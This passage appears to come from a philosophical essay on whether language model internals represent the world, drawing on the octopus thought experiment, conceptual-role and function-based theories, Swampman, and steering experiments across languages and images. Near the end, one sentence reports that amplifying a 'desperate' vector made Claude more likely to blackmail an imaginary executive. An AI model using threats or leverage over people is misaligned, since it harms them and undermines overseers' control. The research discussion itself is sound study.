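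Geiger and colleagues offer two reasons for preferring the simpler algorithm. It may predict more of what the network does elsewhere. Or the larger system may tend to correct the odd response as an error, in which case the simpler algorithm describes the behaviour the system tends towards. If simplicity is the only reason, then whether the network misrepresents anything depends partly on what researchers find it useful to say. But correction doesn't depend on researchers in this way. If training penalised the network for its answer about that pair of faces, the answer was an error before anyone examined the network's internals, and a consumer theorist can say so without mentioning anyone's purposes. Her reason comes from the network's history, which no intervention on the finished network would reveal.

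## Do these states stand for things in the world, or only for words?

A network's history may also matter to a more basic question, which is whether its states stand for anything in the world. Suppose a unit matches every prediction for "cat" in the tests so far. Amplifying it makes the model describe an unnamed forest animal as having whiskers, and in a French text it makes the model write "chat". A sceptic can still object that these tests only compare words with other words. Perhaps the unit stands only for a position among related words, such as "whiskers", "purr" and "chat", and nothing connects those words to any animal.

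In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry with a story. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and starts answering the castaways itself. Its messages may make sense to them. But its skill with the word "coconut" wouldn't help it pick a coconut out of a pile of objects, because it doesn't know what any of the words refer to. Bender and Koller think that a language model trained only on text is in the same position.

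### Meaning without reference

The story assumes that a word gets its meaning from what it refers to. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that this is wrong for many words. "Justice" has no obvious referent. We understand "aphid-sized accordion" and "perpetual motion machine", though no such accordion exists and no such machine could. People can also reason about where the king of San Francisco would live, though the city has no king.

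Their best example is the postage stamp. People who know the word learned, roughly, that a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. They can't have learned a list of referents, because none of them had considered everything that could be a stamp. A country could make its stamps out of glass, or larger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. When credit cards created a new way to pay, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

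Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others. Their view fits stamps better than cats. Anything that does a stamp's job is a stamp, so someone who knows the job knows most of the concept. But a robot that purred and caught mice would not be a cat. If amplifying a unit leads a model to make all the usual inferences about cats, the model may have much of the concept, but reference seems to matter to the rest.

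Piantadosi and Hill also argue that researchers can't work out what a model means from its training data or architecture, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. Much of the evidence they cite is that the distances between models' vectors resemble people's judgements of similarity. Similarity probably doesn't amount to a conceptual role. The distance between "cat" and "animal" is the same in both directions, but only the inference from "cat" to "animal" is valid. "Cat" and "dog" are close together, although being a cat rules out being a dog. Interventions provide better evidence. When Shi replaced one country's vector with another's, the model named a different head of state, which is an inference and not just a similarity.

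Connecting words to things may also be easier than the octopus story suggests. Piantadosi and Hill cite an experiment in which language models needed only a few examples to match colour words to colours, which were given as numerical codes. An octopus that had learned enough about how coconuts relate to other things might likewise recognise one after someone had named a few other objects for it.

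### The case that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that no amount of internal structure is enough, because words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and language models have none of the right kind. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her own thought determines what "bat" means here, so most people would judge that she has said something false, even though everyone else can see the baseball bat and would naturally take her to mean it.

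According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a language model can't settle the matter in this way because it encodes "bat" as the same vector in either sense. But this is true only of the model's initial vector. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) explains that a transformer's attention heads then adjust each word's vector to fit the surrounding text. A researcher could take the later vector for "bat" from a sentence about caves, patch it into a sentence about a baseball match, and ask the model whether the object has wings. If the answer changed to "yes", the vector would be helping to determine which sense of "bat" is meant, as Sita's thought does.

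This matters because the intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require can be quite minimal. On their account, an "implicit" intention is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, which an intervention can reveal. They would reply that the vector must itself be a representation, and that it carries information only about token sequences.

They use a similar argument against the example that suits conceptual-role semantics best. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a language model follows the introduction and elimination rules for "and". These rules have blanks, $A$ and $B$, and describe a conjunction only if something that can be true or false fills the blanks. An electronic AND gate has the same structure, since it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. But the 1s may stand for high voltages or bright lights, and the gate doesn't mean "and".

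The gate's structure doesn't even determine which logical word would be the right label:

| $A$ | $B$ | Output | If 1 means "true" | If 0 means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | true, true → true | false, false → false |

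A logic gate that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1 computes "and" if 1 means "true", but "or" if 0 means "true". A conceptual-role theorist can answer that thinkers, unlike gates, reason and act on the thoughts they accept, and that this shows which value means "true". But it is hard to say what it would mean for a language model to accept a sentence, since it writes news reports and fairy tales by the same procedure.

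Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the syntax of English but wildly different meanings. They think a model trained on its texts would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English. If so, every intervention would have the same effects on both models, and no intervention could show that a unit was about cats.

It is less clear that the two sets of texts could match. If "cat" meant *teapot* in English*, people would presumably write different sentences with it, because teapots don't chase mice. The texts would match only if the things English* describes were related to each other in the same way as the things English describes. Twin Earth's XYZ meets this condition for "water", since the two liquids differ only in their chemistry. The argument therefore shows that text can leave some questions of reference open, but not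 that every interpretation fits the text equally well.

### Functions that reach beyond text

A consumer theorist would look to a state's function for its link to the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) sets two conditions for a state to refer to something outside the system. The state must carry information about that thing, and it must have the function of carrying that information because evolution, learning or training selected it for doing so.

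They think language models easily meet the information condition. People write about the world they live in, so their texts carry information about it. This link is indirect, but so are many of the links between people's thoughts and the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it.

The function condition is harder to meet, because a model's immediate task in its main training is to predict the next token, and success at that task depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore appeal to the later stage in which developers train a model on human preferences. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more accurate one, and training makes the preferred answers more likely. Internal states that carry information about cats will tend to survive if they help the model give true answers about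 cats, so their success depends on cats as well as on text. The model may still give false answers, and then these states fail to do what training selected them for.

One difficulty is that judges reward what they *believe* to be true. If they all share a mistake about cats, training will reward the mistake, so the selected function may be to track what judges accept. The problem is smaller when success doesn't depend only on opinion, for example when developers run a program the model wrote to see whether it works.

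Grindrod objects that it would be odd if such a marginal procedure determined whether a model's states have content, since GPT-3 was already impressive before any tuning of this kind. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, since many simple animals have states with content. This seems right, but it has a surprising consequence for amplification experiments. The same cat feature, with nearly the same effects, could be about words before tuning and about cats afterwards.

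They also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text can sometimes be enough by itself. The same situation can be described in a huge number of ways, so a network can save capacity by tracking the situation instead of memorising the descriptions. Their example is Othello-GPT, whose internal board helps it predict moves. They expect this to happen only in limited domains, because few topics have rules as strict as a board game's.

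Grindrod argues that a model's words can be meaningful because they belong to an existing language, even if the model has no internal states with content of their own. If he is right, a researcher who amplifies a unit may get sentences about cats even though the unit itself is not about cats.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a system's functions derive from what people currently want it to do. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is the chatbot's function, whatever its training rewarded. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function, even if nobody knows about the component. For example, Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive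 in the sea, so on this proposal the minerals' function is to form those plates.

This view suits interpretability research, which mostly aims to explain how well models do the jobs people now use them for. It also allows for error, because a component can fail to make its usual contribution. However, it makes content depend on who is using the model. Suppose one company uses a model to answer questions about pets, and another uses the same model to predict what people will write on a pet forum. A unit might represent cats for the first company and what people write about cats for the second, although nothing inside the model differs.

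### A duplicate without a past

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. The internal states of this duplicate, Swampman, work just as the person's do, but they have no history of evolution or learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an equivalent case for language models, in which an untrained network's random starting parameters happen to be exactly those of a fully trained one.

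Every probe and every intervention would give the same results on the two networks. If amplifying a unit adds whiskers to an animal in one network's story, it does so in the other's. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the unit in the trained network can represent cats and the matching unit in its duplicate can't. On their view, to establish a unit's content, a researcher has to combine experiments with facts about how the network came to be, some of which she normally has because somebody trained it.

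Nicholas Shea takes a more moderate position in his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they can acquire it once Swampman interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success. The duplicate network's states could acquire content in the same way through further training, and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that even a little further training might be enough to start with.

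On the other theories, the duplicate has content sooner. If role is enough for meaning, it has as much meaning as the original from the start. If functions come from deployment, it has content as soon as someone deploys it. Many people will find this more plausible than a difference in content between two identical networks. But a training history provides a standard for what counts as a mistake. If the cat unit becomes active when the trained model reads about a lynx, a consumer theorist can ask whether that response helped in training. The theorist can't ask this about the duplicate, because it was never trained.

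### One direction across languages and drawings

Interventions can test whether a content is tied to a particular word, though they can't reveal a network's history. Translation makes the test fairly simple. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) describes transplanting an activation between translation prompts that involve different concepts. *RomanLens* (2025) illustrates the method with a model translating "sun" from French into Hindi. If researchers patch in activations from prompts for translating "elephant" at any layer from 0 to 15, the most likely output becomes the Hindi word for "elephant".

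*When Meanings Meet* (2026) uses a stricter version. The researchers average the activations for "mill" over several language pairs, none of which include French, then insert the average while the model is translating the word for "skirt" into French. If the model writes "moulin" (French for "mill"), the activation can't simply be promoting a word from the original prompts.

Drawings make the test less dependent on words. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that was active on prose about eyes in several languages. It was also active on the eyes of a face made of typed characters, and on circles representing eyes in SVG, a code for describing drawings. A circle activated the feature only if the code had already drawn the outline of a face.

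They then gave the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiling face and asked for a drawing in a similar style. Amplifying a feature labelled "say cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. Suppressing "say smile" produced a frown, and suppressing it about half as strongly produced a straight mouth. These are individual examples from work they present as preliminary.

In SVG, whiskers are lines with coordinates. A direction that only raised the score of the word "cat" might put that word into the code, but it wouldn't produce the lines for whiskers. A researcher should still check that the model didn't first write a comment such as "cat ears" and then draw shapes to match it.

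### From text to pictures and back

In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test on three models that generate both text and images. For each of eight concepts, they made 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and 100 pairs of images that differed in the same way. They averaged the differences in activation to get one direction from text and another from images. They then added each direction to the model's activations during both text and image generation.

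Another AI model compared each altered output with an unaltered one and judged which showed more of the concept. Zeng and colleagues summarised its judgements over a range of strengths as a score from 0 to 1. They define "recovery" as the score of a direction from the other medium divided by the score of a direction from the same medium. In a model called UniAR, with the directions added in the middle layers, recovery averaged 84 per cent for images and 74 per cent for text. The averages over all three models and several ranges of layers varied greatly by concept:

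| Concept | Text direction used on images | Image direction used on text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All eight concepts | 1.04 | 0.68 |

Recovery is the text direction's score divided by the image direction's score, so it can exceed 1 even when both directions steer poorly. When tested on images, directions from images scored 0.83 in UniAR but only 0.44 and 0.43 in the other two models. A text direction that scored 0.48 would have a recovery of 1.09 if the image direction scored 0.44, but only 0.58 if the image direction scored 0.83.

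The transfer from text to images is still good evidence that the content is not tied to one word. These models choose from separate sets of tokens for words and for pieces of an image, so a direction that only promoted the word "happy" would not be expected to put a smile in a picture. Text and images partly share the direction from sad to happy. Overall similarity between happy sentences and happy images does not explain the transfer, since in UniAR's middle layers happy images were on average over ten times nearer to *sad* images than to happy sentences.

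*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* suggests that two vectors can have much the same use without even this much overlap. In three models that read images but write only text, emotion vectors from text worked at image positions about as well as vectors from images, although the two kinds of vector had low similarity.

*Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* takes a "red" direction from Gemma 2 9B, a text-only model, and adds it at the image positions of a model that can process images. That model then reported something yellow as yellow-orange at a strength of about 25, orange at about 50 and red at about 75. If the direction had only promoted the word "red", there would be no reason for "orange" to appear in between.

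### What transfer leaves open

Other results from Zeng and colleagues show why a direction's effect on pictures doesn't settle what it represents. They made a direction from pairs of sentences with the same meaning in English and French, such as "I love apples" and "J'adore des pommes". When they applied it to images, the pictures acquired mansard roofs, Art Nouveau posters and invented French-looking words, although the sentences had nothing to do with roofs. The direction may represent something broad, such as Frenchness, or it may represent the French language, which the model associates with French buildings. Similarly, a "say cat" feature could represent the word "cat" and produce whiskers because the model associates that word with them. To find out whether the feature represents the word or the animal, a researcher would need a context that separates the two, such as a drawing of a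 sign that says "cat".

Even if the word hypothesis fails, someone who doubts that the unit refers to cats can accept all these results. They show that the unit's role covers French, Hindi, drawings and photographs as well as English. But pixel files are also inputs and outputs, so adding them enlarges what Block calls a short-armed role without extending it to any animal. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly write that a model that receives pixels still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in pixels.

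Training a model on pictures as well as text weakens the argument from English*. If speakers of English* used "cat" for teapots, they would put the word under photographs of teapots, and a model trained on their text and photographs would end up with different weights from one trained on ours. A sceptic can still suppose that the photographs, too, could have come from a different world, but the same doubt applies to what reaches a person's eyes, so the objection is no longer specific to language models.

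A state's role may extend beyond words to actions. The "desperate" vector made Claude more likely to blackmail an executive, so it affected what the model did as well as how it described things. But the executive was imaginary, and the blackmail consisted of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a stronger case in recent robots trained on images, language and movement. Training preserves some of these robots' internal states because they help the robot act successfully in a physical environment. Suppose a researcher set such a state to its usual value for "cat on the left" when the cat was on the right. If the robot then reached left, it would miss a real cat. A consumer theorist could say that the state had misrepresented where the cat was, and could cite the robot's training to explain why this counts as a failure.
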